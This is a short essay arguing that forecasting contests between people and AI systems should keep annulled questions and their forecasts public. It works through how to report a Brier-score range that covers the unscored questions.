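Forecasts on annulled questions should stay public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which covers political forecasts by several AI systems, keeps annulled questions on display so that the record is complete, and gives the forecast dates. The record of a contest between people and AI needs both sides' forecasts, because an annulled question can affect the ranking only if the two sides disagreed on it. Forecasts made soon after a question opened are also worth publishing.

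With those forecasts, anyone can calculate the range of Brier scores possible if the missing questions had been scored. If they all had the same forecast *f*, the width of the range is the share of questions missing multiplied by |2*f* − 1|. For the 2025 contest, that is 1/33 × 0.5, or about 0.015. The contest's entry could then read: "33 questions asked, 32 scored, one annulled on January 30 with the crowd at 75%. Brier score 0.17, or 0.167 to 0.182 including the annulled question."

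Platforms might object that a worst-case range makes a sound record look doubtful, since the extremes are so unlikely. They could publish the expected score under random annulment next to the range. For the 64 AI questions, that score would have been 0.205. Publishing a range also wouldn't require reopening old arguments over how a question should have resolved, because the range covers both answers.
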